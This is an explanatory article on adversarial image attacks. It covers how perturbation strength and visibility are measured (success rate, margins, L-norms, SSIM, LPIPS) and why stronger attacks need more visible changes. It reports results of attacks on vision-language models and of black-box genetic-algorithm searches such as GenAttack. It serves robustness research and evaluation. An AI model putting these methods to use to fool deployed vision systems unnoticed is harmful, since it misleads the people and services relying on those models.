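# Attack strength against visibility in adversarial images, and the fitness functions that balance them

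## Adversarial images and how strength and visibility are measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person would still read the input correctly. With images, the alteration is usually a small change to the colour values of the pixels. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives a typical example. The image classifier VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after each colour value is changed by at most 4 steps out of 255, which a viewer doesn't notice.

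The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered image x′ and the original x, so x′ = x + δ. It can be very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. That model is old, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still describes adversarial examples as widespread across model designs and applications. Every defence it considers promising has a drawback, such as lower accuracy on ordinary images.

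Attackers and robustness testers both care about a perturbation's strength, which is how reliably and decisively it fools the model, and its visibility, which is how noticeable it is to a person. Guo and colleagues observe that the two often conflict, because stronger perturbations typically succeed more often but are easier to see. Any method that balances them must first measure each numerically.

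### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong label, a randomly chosen one and the hardest.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to push the output towards an error. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output, and each submission is called a query. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

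Black-box attackers have one of two levels of access to a model, and the level determines which strength measures they can use. In NIST's terms, a score-based attacker receives the model's confidence scores, while a decision-based attacker receives only the final label. Some attackers avoid querying the target during the search by building the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping it also fools the target. For other attackers, the main limitation is the number of queries needed, though NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Genetic algorithms, which evolve better perturbations from a population of candidates, suit the black-box setting because they don't need gradients. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) presented an early genetic attack that uses confidence scores.

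### Strength: success rate and confidence margin

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack works:

success rate = (successful adversarial examples ÷ all adversarial examples) × 100%

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns the label the attacker chose. A classifier that is 80% accurate already gets 20% of images wrong, and Carlini and Wagner point out that the easiest attack on those images is to change nothing. Counting them would credit the attack with the model's own mistakes, so a fair success rate is measured only on images that the model labels correctly before the attack.

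A success rate describes a set of images. For a single image the usual measure is the confidence margin:

margin = (highest score of any wrong label) − (score of the true label)

The margin is negative while the model is right and positive once the attack has succeeded. If the model gives "robin" 0.40 and "wren" 0.55 for a picture of a robin, the margin is 0.15. For a targeted attack, the margin is the score of the target label minus the highest score among the others. Margins are useful during a search because they show which unsuccessful candidates are closer to fooling the model, but a decision-based attacker cannot calculate them.

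"Score" here can mean either a logit or a probability. Many classifiers first produce a raw number for each label, called the logit, and then use the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the robin's margin of 0.15 in probabilities is ln(0.55/0.40), or about 0.32, in logits. An attacker who can see the probabilities can therefore calculate the logit margin.

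The choice between them can matter a great deal. Carlini and Wagner ran a gradient-based attack on handwritten digits with both versions of the margin and otherwise the same set-up. Against the hardest target label, the version with probabilities succeeded on 18% of 1,000 instances and the version with logits on 100%. The average size of the perturbation (the L2 distance defined below) was 2.93 with probabilities and 6.03 with logits, because the average covered only successful attacks. Visibility figures can therefore mislead when read without success rates, since leaving out the difficult images on which an attack fails makes its perturbations look smaller.

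Even with a positive margin, a misclassification may be fragile. Carlini and Wagner's method has a parameter κ (kappa), the minimum logit margin the attacker requires. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that at κ = 0 any slight further change to the image may undo the misclassification. Saving the file can be enough, because the search usually produces fractional colour values, which have to be rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image.

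### Visibility: counting and adding up the changes

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, call human judgement the only correct way to measure the quality of images that people will look at, and then concede that it is usually too slow and expensive. Attacks therefore rely on formulas that compare the altered image with the original. Suppose the image has n colour values, each between 0 and 1, and δᵢ is the change to value number i. The simplest measures are:

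- L0 = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- mean squared error (MSE) = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ÷ n
- peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) = 10 · log₁₀(1 ÷ MSE), in decibels

L0 ignores the size of each change, so a pixel that goes from black to white counts the same as one that changes by a single step. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its red, green and blue values has changed, whereas an earlier attack that they compare against counts each colour separately. The two counts can differ by a factor of three. Coverage is the share of the image's pixels that the perturbation alters, which is L0 counted in pixels and divided by the total.

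L∞ measures the largest change to any single value but not how many values changed, so a perturbation with a tiny L∞ can cover the whole picture. L2 depends on both the number and the size of the changes, so the same L2 can come from many faint changes or a few strong ones.

For images of a fixed size, MSE and PSNR give no information beyond L2. MSE is L2 squared and divided by the number of values in the image, and PSNR is MSE on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for fainter perturbations. When every value changes by the same amount, L2 grows with image size but MSE and PSNR do not. A change of 0.01 to every value gives a PSNR of 40 dB on any image, but an L2 of about 0.55 on a 32×32 colour image and about 5.2 on the 299×299 images that Inception v3 takes.

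Papers on different attacks have also tended to report different norms. A comparison table by Chen and colleagues lists L∞ for the fast gradient sign method, a quick, single-step white-box attack; L0 for the one-pixel attack; and L2 for ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. Chen and colleagues conclude that such figures cannot show which perturbation is better.

### Two perturbations with the same L2

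A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. One perturbation might raise every value by 0.01, about two and a half steps out of 255. Another might raise only 31 values, each by 0.1, or about 25 steps.

| Measure | All 3,072 values changed by 0.01 | 31 values changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.554 | 0.557 |
| MSE | 0.000100 | 0.000101 |
| PSNR | 40.0 dB | 40.0 dB |
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
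| Share of colour values changed | 100% | 1.0% |
| Coverage (share of pixels) | 100% | 1.1% to 3.0% |

The sums of squares are nearly equal, since 3,072 × 0.01² is 0.3072 and 31 × 0.1² is 0.31. Coverage in the sparse case is a range because the 31 values could be in as few as 11 pixels or as many as 31.

The two changes have the same L2, MSE and PSNR. A person would see a very slight overall brightening from one and, most likely, a handful of coloured specks from the other. The specks could stand out on a smooth sky but might not on gravel. A fitness function that penalises only L2 penalises both changes equally, so other parts of the search determine what share of the image is altered.

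L0 and L∞ do separate these two perturbations, but it is easy to construct a pair that none of the five measures separates. Raising a random half of the 3,072 values by 0.01 and lowering the other half by 0.01 gives the same five measurements as the uniform brightening, but the result is faint grain. None of the formulas depends on where a change falls or what surrounds it. Blur is the standard example because it causes a large perceptual change but a small L2 change (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*).

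### Structural similarity and deep features

The structural similarity index (SSIM) of Wang and colleagues compares small windows of the two images instead of single values. In each window it uses the mean brightness of the original and the altered image (m and m′), their variances (s² and s′²) and the covariance c between them:

SSIM = ((2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂)) ÷ ((m² + m′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂))

The factor with the means compares brightness. The factor with the variances and the covariance compares contrast and structure, where structure is the pattern left after removing brightness and contrast. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by nearly zero; for pixel values between 0 and 1, they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The window is 11×11 pixels with more weight at its centre, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and scores can be negative.

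SSIM does distinguish the brightening from the grain. On a flat mid-grey patch, SSIM is 0.9998 for the brightening and about 0.90 for the grain. On a patch with strong texture (a standard deviation of 0.2), the same grain scores about 0.999, which is consistent with how busy surroundings hide noise.

Wang and colleagues showed that images with the same MSE can have very different SSIM scores. They distorted a photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 on the 0–255 scale. The SSIM was 0.99 for a shift in brightness, 0.92 for a contrast stretch, 0.77 for scattered black and white dots, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression. In another test, they took a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30 and searched for the highest and lowest SSIM they could reach without changing the MSE. They got 0.93 and −0.54.

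A high SSIM does not prove that a change is invisible. Wang and colleagues designed the index to measure quality, and they stress that a distortion can be clearly visible without being objectionable. The contrast-stretched image of boats scores 0.92, though they say the difference is easy to see. Because SSIM is averaged over small windows, it can also stay high when a large photograph has a small, conspicuous mark, since most windows still score perfectly. It can miss colour changes too, as Wang and colleagues calculated it from brightness alone and cautioned that colour might matter more in other data. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for shifts and warps.

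Zhang and colleagues proposed LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the two images inside a neural network. Both images go through a network already trained on another task, such as the classifiers AlexNet or VGG. At several layers, the method takes the list of activations at each position, scales it to length 1, and subtracts one image's list from the other's:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y′)‖²

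Here y and y′ are the scaled activations for the original and the altered image, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and w holds a weight for each channel of the layer. Lower scores mean greater similarity. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even before that fitting, the networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time across six test sets, compared with about 63% for both L2 and SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

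LPIPS scores depend on the underlying network, so values from AlexNet and VGG are not comparable. The human judgements LPIPS is based on covered noise, blur, warping, compression and the artefacts of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. It is also awkward to use a neural network to confirm that a perturbation designed to fool neural networks is faint. Guo and colleagues list PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS among the current measures of imperceptibility, and add that computed scores do not always agree with human vision.

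### Imperceptible and natural-looking

Papers often use "imperceptible" for two different properties. Strictly, a perturbation is imperceptible if a person sees no difference between the altered image and the original. It is natural-looking if a person sees something but has no reason to suspect it. NIST covers both when it describes trigger objects that are "imperceptible or innocuous to humans".

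Stickers on a road sign are the familiar example of an innocuous change. Guo and colleagues also describe printed patches made with image generators, which resemble ordinary textures and fooled the object detector YOLOv3 more than 80% of the time. Such a patch would score badly on every measure above because they all compare the image with its original, but a passer-by has no original to compare it with. In human tests of imperceptibility, participants try to tell altered images from originals. To test natural appearance, it makes more sense to show them only the altered image and ask whether anything looks wrong.

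Real attackers may not need to make their changes invisible. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimised perturbations.

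## Why a stronger attack usually needs a more visible change

The conflict between strength and visibility appears even in a linear classifier, the simplest image classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Deep networks are more complicated, but many attacks approximate them as linear for small changes to the image.

### The smallest change that fools a linear classifier

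Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels with the score

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of colour values, w holds one weight for each value, b is a constant, and w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The score f(x) is positive when the classifier picks the true label and negative when it picks the wrong one, so it is the confidence margin with its sign reversed. The images with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary.

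A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To bring an image with score f to the boundary, the attacker needs w·δ = −f. Many perturbations do this, and the smallest one depends on the measure of size:

- In L2, the smallest change is f/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The attacker changes each value in proportion to its weight, which gives δ = −f·w/‖w‖₂².
- In L∞, the smallest change is f/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker changes every value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight.

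The margin is 0 at the boundary. To reach a margin of m, an attacker has to lower the score to −m, and the smallest changes become (f + m)/‖w‖₂ and (f + m)/‖w‖₁. A larger margin therefore always needs a larger perturbation.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the score is 1, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and ‖w‖₂ is about 0.554.

| Goal | Change to each value (L∞) | L2 | PSNR |
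|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the boundary (m = 0) | 0.033, or about 8/255 | 1.80 | 29.7 dB |
| Go as far again past it (m = 1) | 0.065, or about 17/255 | 3.61 | 23.7 dB |

Each value contributes only about 0.0003 to the shift in the score, but 3,072 such contributions add up to 1 if they all shift the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by about 0.02, because most of the contributions cancel out. A black-box attacker has to estimate the signs and might get three quarters of them right. The wrong quarter cancels a third of the correct changes, which halves the shift, so the attacker needs about 17/255 just to reach the boundary. How visible an attack has to be therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier.

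### Fixed-budget and smallest-change attacks

Attack designers usually fix one of the two aims and optimise the other. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker chooses a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and looks for the strongest attack within it. Guo and colleagues write this as

maximise D(F(x), F(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where F is the model and D measures how far its output has moved. The classic example is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). It calculates the gradient of the model's error once and moves every colour value by ε in the direction that increases the error. On the linear classifier above, this is exactly the best L∞ perturbation. The method spends the whole budget on every image, including images that needed much less.

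A smallest-change attack instead requires a wrong label and minimises the size of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this approach in *DeepFool* (2015). A linear classifier has a boundary between the true label and each wrong label, and the smallest perturbation leads straight to the nearest boundary. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current image, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats the calculation from the new point. It stops as soon as the label changes, as *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, so the final margin is usually close to zero. The size of the perturbation can also measure the model's robustness, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

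Carlini and Wagner's attack is also designed to find a small change, but one that reaches the margin κ. It minimises the perturbation's size plus a constant times a penalty that falls until the margin reaches κ. In the linear case, κ is the m in (f + m)/‖w‖₂.

Fixed-budget attacks are easiest to compare by their success rates at the same budget ε, and smallest-change attacks by the size of their perturbations at the same success rate.

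### Where deep networks depart from the linear case

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of a linear classifier's fixed weights. The gradient changes with the image, and the boundary can curve, so dividing the score by the size of the gradient gives only a local estimate of the distance to the boundary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as very effective in practice but notes that it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change on a neural network.

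A larger budget still tends to help. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. In these models, a vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, which a language model then uses to produce text. The VEAttack method needs access only to the encoder, here a version of the widely used CLIP. It searches for a perturbation that makes the encoder's output as different as possible from its output for the original image.

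The researchers attacked 500 random images and scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people. The average score across three models was 104.8 without an attack. With an L∞ limit of 2/255 or 4/255, it fell to:

| Attack | Caption score at 2/255 | Caption score at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MIX.Attack | 62.4 | 47.0 |
| VT-Attack | 49.3 | 18.0 |
| AttackVLM-ii | 36.0 | 21.2 |
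| VEAttack | 9.8 | 5.8 |

Every attack did more damage with the larger budget, as the linear case predicts. But VEAttack at 2/255 did more damage than any of the others at 4/255, so a better method can be both stronger and fainter than a worse one. On two sets of questions about images, though, VT-Attack at 4/255 did more damage than VEAttack at 2/255.

Mei and colleagues found that VEAttack's effect levelled off at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. They suspect the cause is a gap between the encoder's output and the features that reach the language model. A simpler explanation may be that the captions were already almost worthless at 4/255, which left little room for the score to fall. Either way, raising the budget beyond 8/255 makes the perturbation more visible without making the attack much stronger.

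### What makes a larger change necessary

A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular label, which can't be closer than the nearest boundary an untargeted attack could cross and may be much further away. If the boundaries for "wren", "finch" and "toaster" lie at L2 distances of 1.8, 2.5 and 6 from a picture of a robin, an untargeted attack needs a change of at least 1.8, and an attack aimed at "toaster" needs at least 6.

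A universal perturbation has to work on many images, which may need different changes. With a linear classifier and two labels, the same direction works for every image with the same true label, and the image furthest from the boundary determines how large the perturbation must be. Images with the other label need the opposite direction, so no single perturbation can fool the classifier on both groups. Deep networks have many labels and a different gradient at each image. If the gradients at k images are equally large and at right angles, and the scores are equal, a perturbation that works on all of them needs √k times the L2 norm of a perturbation for one image, or ten times as much for 100 images. Real gradients overlap to varying degrees, and attackers usually accept failure on some images, so this example only illustrates how the required size can grow.

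An attacker without access to the target model can build the perturbation on a substitute, but it must then be larger because the substitute's gradient points in a somewhat different direction. In the linear case, the required L2 norm is f/(ρ‖w‖₂), where f is the score margin the attack must overcome, w is the target's weights, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two models' weights. If ρ is 0.25, the perturbation has to be four times as large as one built on the target itself.

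Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a model more robust. If the training halves the gradient without changing the score, the smallest successful perturbation doubles in size.

Mei and colleagues measured the effects of both transfer and robust training. They built perturbations on ordinary CLIP and on FARE, a version of CLIP with adversarial training at 4/255, and tested them on several vision-language models. They allowed 8/255 for transfer between versions of CLIP and 16/255 for transfer to models with other encoders. The caption scores were:

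| Perturbation built on | LLaVA with CLIP (8/255) | LLaVA with FARE (8/255) | MiniGPT-4 (16/255) | mPLUG-Owl2 (16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 |

The perturbations built on CLIP nearly destroyed LLaVA's captions when it used CLIP as its encoder, but barely affected them when it used the robust encoder FARE. Even at 16/255, they lowered mPLUG-Owl2's score by only about 6%. FARE was also harder to attack directly. At the same 8/255, a perturbation built on FARE cut the score by about half, while the equivalent attack on CLIP cut it by 97%. However, LLaVA's captions of unaltered images were worse with FARE than with CLIP.

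Perturbations built on the robust encoder FARE transferred much better to MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 than those built on CLIP with the same budget. Mei and colleagues suggest that a robust encoder does not respond to faint, model-specific noise, so the search has to disrupt features that other models also use. An attacker can therefore reduce the visible change needed for transfer by choosing a robust substitute.

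The larger change needed for transfer also complicates a comparison between VEAttack and M-Attack, a black-box attack that Li and colleagues (2025) designed for closed models such as GPT-4o. On 500 random images, the average L2 was 4.39 for VEAttack and 15.34 for M-Attack. Mei and colleagues measured attack strength by the similarity between CLIP's features for the altered and original images, where a lower similarity means a stronger attack. The similarity was 0.444 for VEAttack and 0.549 for M-Attack, so VEAttack appears stronger with less than a third of the L2.

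The comparison is uneven because VEAttack optimises its perturbations on CLIP-L/14, the same encoder that produces the similarity score, whereas M-Attack has to work on models it can't inspect. The result shows how much fainter an attack can be when it has access to the encoder, but not that VEAttack would beat M-Attack on a closed model at either size.

### When an attack can become fainter without failing

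A stronger attack requires a more visible change only when the current attack is already efficient, meaning that no perturbation of the same visibility would be stronger. Many successful attacks are inefficient, and the easiest inefficiency to remove is excess size. Suppose a fixed-budget attack changes every value by 16/255 in the linear example, where about 8.3/255 is enough. The attacker can halve the perturbation, check whether the label is still wrong, and continue with a binary search between sizes that fail and sizes that succeed. Ten queries locate the smallest successful size to within about a thousandth of the original size.

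The attack still succeeds, and the perturbation shrinks by almost half. But the margin falls from 0.93 to nearly zero, so an attacker who expects rounding or compression would stop shrinking the perturbation earlier. Early attacks commonly used larger perturbations than they needed. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that DeepFool's perturbations were smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

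An attack can also be inefficient because it pursues the wrong intermediate goal or changes the wrong parts of the image. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this from an attack that hides a chosen object in a photograph from a vision-language model so that the model can't reveal private details. The attack uses the gradients of the model's vision encoder to reduce both the attention the encoder gives to the object's region and the information it passes on from there.

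The researchers tested VIP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had correctly detected the object before the attack. They asked each model whether the object was in the altered picture. The main experiment set no limit on the perturbation, but each run ended once the model stopped detecting the object. Detection fell to 10.5% on Instruct-BLIP, 6.1% on BLIP2-T5 and 1.7% on LLaVA. The average SSIM was 0.864 on Instruct-BLIP, 0.893 on BLIP2-T5 and 0.769 on LLaVA. The perturbations were easier to see in flat, uniform areas than in textured ones.

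LLaVA had both the lowest detection rate and the lowest image quality, but the attack settings differed between models, so this doesn't isolate the trade-off between strength and visibility. Comparing versions of VIP on the same model is more informative. An earlier version targeted only attention. On LLaVA, adding the second goal cut detection from 7.0% to 1.7% but lowered SSIM from 0.818 to 0.769, the usual trade-off. On Instruct-BLIP, it cut detection from 28.6% to 10.5% and raised SSIM from 0.838 to 0.864. The earlier version was inefficient on that model, so the attack could become both stronger and less visible.

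Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also repeated the attack with two L∞ limits:

| Model | L∞ limit | Object still detected | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 0.2 (51/255) | 12.2% | 0.804 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 0.2 (51/255) | 7.9% | 0.638 |
| Instruct-BLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 |

On both models, the tightest limit gave the best image quality and the weakest attack. On BLIP2-T5, however, no limit was better than a limit of 0.2 on both measures. The researchers' explanation is that how much change a viewer overlooks depends on the texture of each region, so a single generous limit for the whole image can lead the search to a poor solution. On Instruct-BLIP, the attack with a limit of 0.2 hid the object slightly more often than the attack without one, but its images had a much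 lower SSIM.

### Fooling rates when the image itself breaks down

An attack can also achieve a very strong result by ruining the picture. For the master's thesis *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) trained image generators to produce adversarial versions of photographs of ten dog breeds. The training images contained perturbations from four existing attacks, each at five strengths from 0.01 to 0.20. Areia then tested the generated images on five classifiers, counting only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

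The first generator reached a fooling rate (attack success rate) of up to 91.21%. Areia then built a second one, MOSA-GAN, which trains against two other networks. One, weighted 0.65, rewards realistic images, and the other, weighted 0.35, rewards adversarial features. According to the thesis's abstract, MOSA-GAN reached a fooling rate of 89.63% with much better image quality, which suggests that the improvement lowered the fooling rate by less than two percentage points.

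The detailed results show a larger cost:

| Measure | First generator | MOSA-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 87% to 91% | 66.0% to 84.2% |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.24 to 0.31 |
| FID (lower is better) | 251 to 275 | 32.6 to 37.4 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's features for two sets of images. MOSA-GAN's figures are averages over the five perturbation strengths for each combination of attack and classifier, so the 89.63% in the abstract appears to be a peak.

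The first generator's fooling rate is also a poor baseline. An adversarial example has to remain readable to a person, but Areia found that the generator's images were often unrecognisable, with only silhouettes and colours faintly visible. A classifier that guesses at random among ten breeds is wrong 90% of the time, so meaningless images would produce a fooling rate of about 90%. With the fast gradient sign method and the classifier AlexNet, the strength of the original perturbations made almost no difference, as the fooling rate was 89.46% at a strength of 0.01 and 89.97% at 0.20. The damage probably came from the generator's poor reconstruction of the photographs rather than from anything it had learned about attacks.

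## How a genetic algorithm searches for a perturbation

A better search can let an attacker fool the same model with a fainter change. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate perturbations. It scores every candidate, breeds new ones from the best-scoring, and repeats until one fools the model.

### One generation, step by step

The attacker first chooses an encoding, which is the list of numbers that describes a candidate. The most direct encoding lists the change to every colour value in the image. The starting population is usually random noise. Chen and colleagues vary the noise's variance, the number of noise points and their size so that the first candidates differ from one another. Each generation then repeats the same steps:

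1. Add each candidate to the original image and query the model with the result.
2. Calculate each candidate's fitness from the model's output, and sometimes also from a measure of visibility.
3. Stop if a candidate has succeeded or the query budget has run out. (Some attacks continue after the first success to make the perturbation fainter.)
4. Select pairs of parents at random, giving fitter candidates a better chance.
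5. Cross each pair over to make a child, which takes each of its numbers from one parent or the other.
6. Mutate the child by adding a small random amount to some of its numbers.
7. Replace the old population with the children.

Suppose an image has only four colour values, and the attacker lets each one change by at most 5 steps out of 255. One parent changes the values by +3, −2, +5 and 0, and the other by −1, +4, +5 and −3. A child might take its first and third values from the first parent and the rest from the second, which gives +3, +4, +5 and −3. If a mutation adds 2 to the second value, the algorithm cuts the resulting +6 back to +5.

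Crossover can combine useful changes that two parents found separately. Mutation supplies values that neither parent had; without it, the search could only recombine the starting noise.

Many genetic algorithms also use elitism, copying the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation. This keeps the best score from falling, but a strong elite candidate can narrow the search by displacing others.

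### Choosing the parents

The oldest selection rule is roulette selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness. If six candidates have fitness values of 0.90, 0.45, 0.60, 0.79, 0.95 and 0.85, the total is 4.54, and the first candidate's chance is 0.90/4.54, or about 0.20.

Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and makes the fittest of them a parent. Softmax selection gives each candidate a chance proportional to exp(fitness/τ), where a lower "temperature" τ favours the fittest candidates more strongly. The same six candidates have quite different chances under the three rules:

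| Fitness | Roulette | Tournament of two | Softmax, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Roulette selection barely distinguishes the best candidate from the third best. It also fails if fitness can be negative. With two candidates at −1 and −3, the total is −4, so the better one has a 0.25 chance of being selected and the worse one 0.75. With candidates at 1 and −3, the calculated probability for the better one is −0.5. This matters for adversarial attacks because confidence margins are negative until an attack succeeds.

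Adding a constant to every fitness removes the negative numbers but weakens the selection. If the six candidates each gained 10 points, their chances would all lie between 0.16 and 0.17. Adding a constant doesn't change the probabilities in tournament or softmax selection.

### Queries instead of gradients

None of these steps needs a gradient. Selection depends only on which candidates score better, so the algorithm also works when part of the system has no useful gradient, such as a JPEG compression step before the classifier.

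The drawback is the number of queries, roughly the population size multiplied by the number of generations. Six candidates over 1,000 generations need about 6,000 queries. The alternative is to estimate the gradient by nudging each colour value up and down, which takes two queries per value. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calculates that one full estimate for Inception v3 would take 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries. ZOO, the gradient-estimating attack mentioned earlier, avoids this by updating one randomly chosen value at a time, but then needs a great many updates.

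A genetic algorithm tests changes to all 268,203 values in one query. The resulting score doesn't show which changes helped, so finding them takes many generations. Using fewer numbers is one way to make the search easier.

### Encoding every pixel or a few parameters

Some attacks describe the whole perturbation with a few parameters. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) uses five Instagram-style photo filters. Each filter has two parameters to evolve, its intensity and how strongly it is blended into the original image, for a total of ten.

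Other attacks encode light that an attacker could shine on a real object. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) evolves the location, colour and intensity of a patch of reflected light. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) evolves the physical parameters of a group of laser spots to lower the classifier's confidence in the true label, and stops once the classifier mislabels the image. The attacker then recreates the spots with a laser pointer.

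A genetic algorithm needs fewer evaluations when it has fewer parameters to search. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) evolve the strength, frequency and other parameters of simulated wrinkles with a population of 8 and at most 350 evaluations per image. Searching over every pixel of a similarly sized image can take thousands of evaluations.

A small encoding also fixes the perturbation's appearance before the search begins. A filter can recolour a photograph but can't add faint grain to a patch of gravel, and every candidate in a laser attack looks like a laser spot. The designers therefore largely determine how visible the perturbation will be when they choose the encoding and its permitted ranges. At a strength of 0, a photo filter leaves the image unchanged, so the search can make its effect arbitrarily faint. The wrinkle attack has no such setting, because its brightness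 range makes even the mildest candidate darken some part of the picture by at least 20%.

The same restriction can help an attack look natural. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* uses triangles of light in its physical experiments because more complicated polygons, though possibly more effective, would look unnatural and be harder to project.

### GenAttack

GenAttack is a targeted attack that searches over changes to the whole image. It starts with uniform random noise within an L∞ limit and gives each candidate the fitness

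fitness = ln(p) − ln(sum of the probabilities of all other labels)

where p is the model's probability for the target label. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is ln(p/(1 − p)). The logarithm matters early on, when p is tiny. An increase from 0.1% to 1% raises the fitness by 2.3, about as much as an increase from 50% to 91%.

The formula differs slightly from the confidence margin, which compares the target label only with the highest-scoring other label. The formula compares it with all the other labels combined, so a target label with 40% probability can be the model's top choice and still have a fitness of −0.41.

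GenAttack limits visibility only by clipping every change to the permitted range after mutation. Its fitness function does not measure visibility, so a candidate that uses the whole range is as acceptable as one that uses half of it, and the search does not favor perturbations fainter than the limit requires.

GenAttack uses softmax selection, which works with negative fitness, and keeps the fittest candidate through elitism. Its published crossover formula takes a share of fitness₁/(fitness₁ + fitness₂) of the child's values from the first parent. Fitness is negative whenever the target's probability is below 50%, so this formula would wrongly favour the weaker parent during most of the search. The accompanying text refers to "selection probabilities", so the actual attack may have used the softmax values, which would avoid the error.

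To help make the search practical on larger images, the algorithm can evolve the noise on a coarser grid and enlarge it to the size of the image, so that one number changes several neighbouring pixels. Alzantot and colleagues give the reduced size as 96. If that means 96 pixels per side, the search covers 27,648 numbers instead of 268,203.

The second addition makes mutations smaller and less frequent when the search stalls. At first, each value has a 50% chance of mutating, by up to 40% of the L∞ limit. Whenever the best fitness goes 100 generations without improving, both figures shrink by a tenth, down to minimums of 10% and 15%.

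Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, choosing a random target label for each image. They used a population of six, which had given a good balance between the number of generations and the number of queries in a test on 20 images. The query counts are medians over successful attacks:

| Model attacked | L∞ limit | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries | ZOO success | ZOO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
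| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| Inception v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

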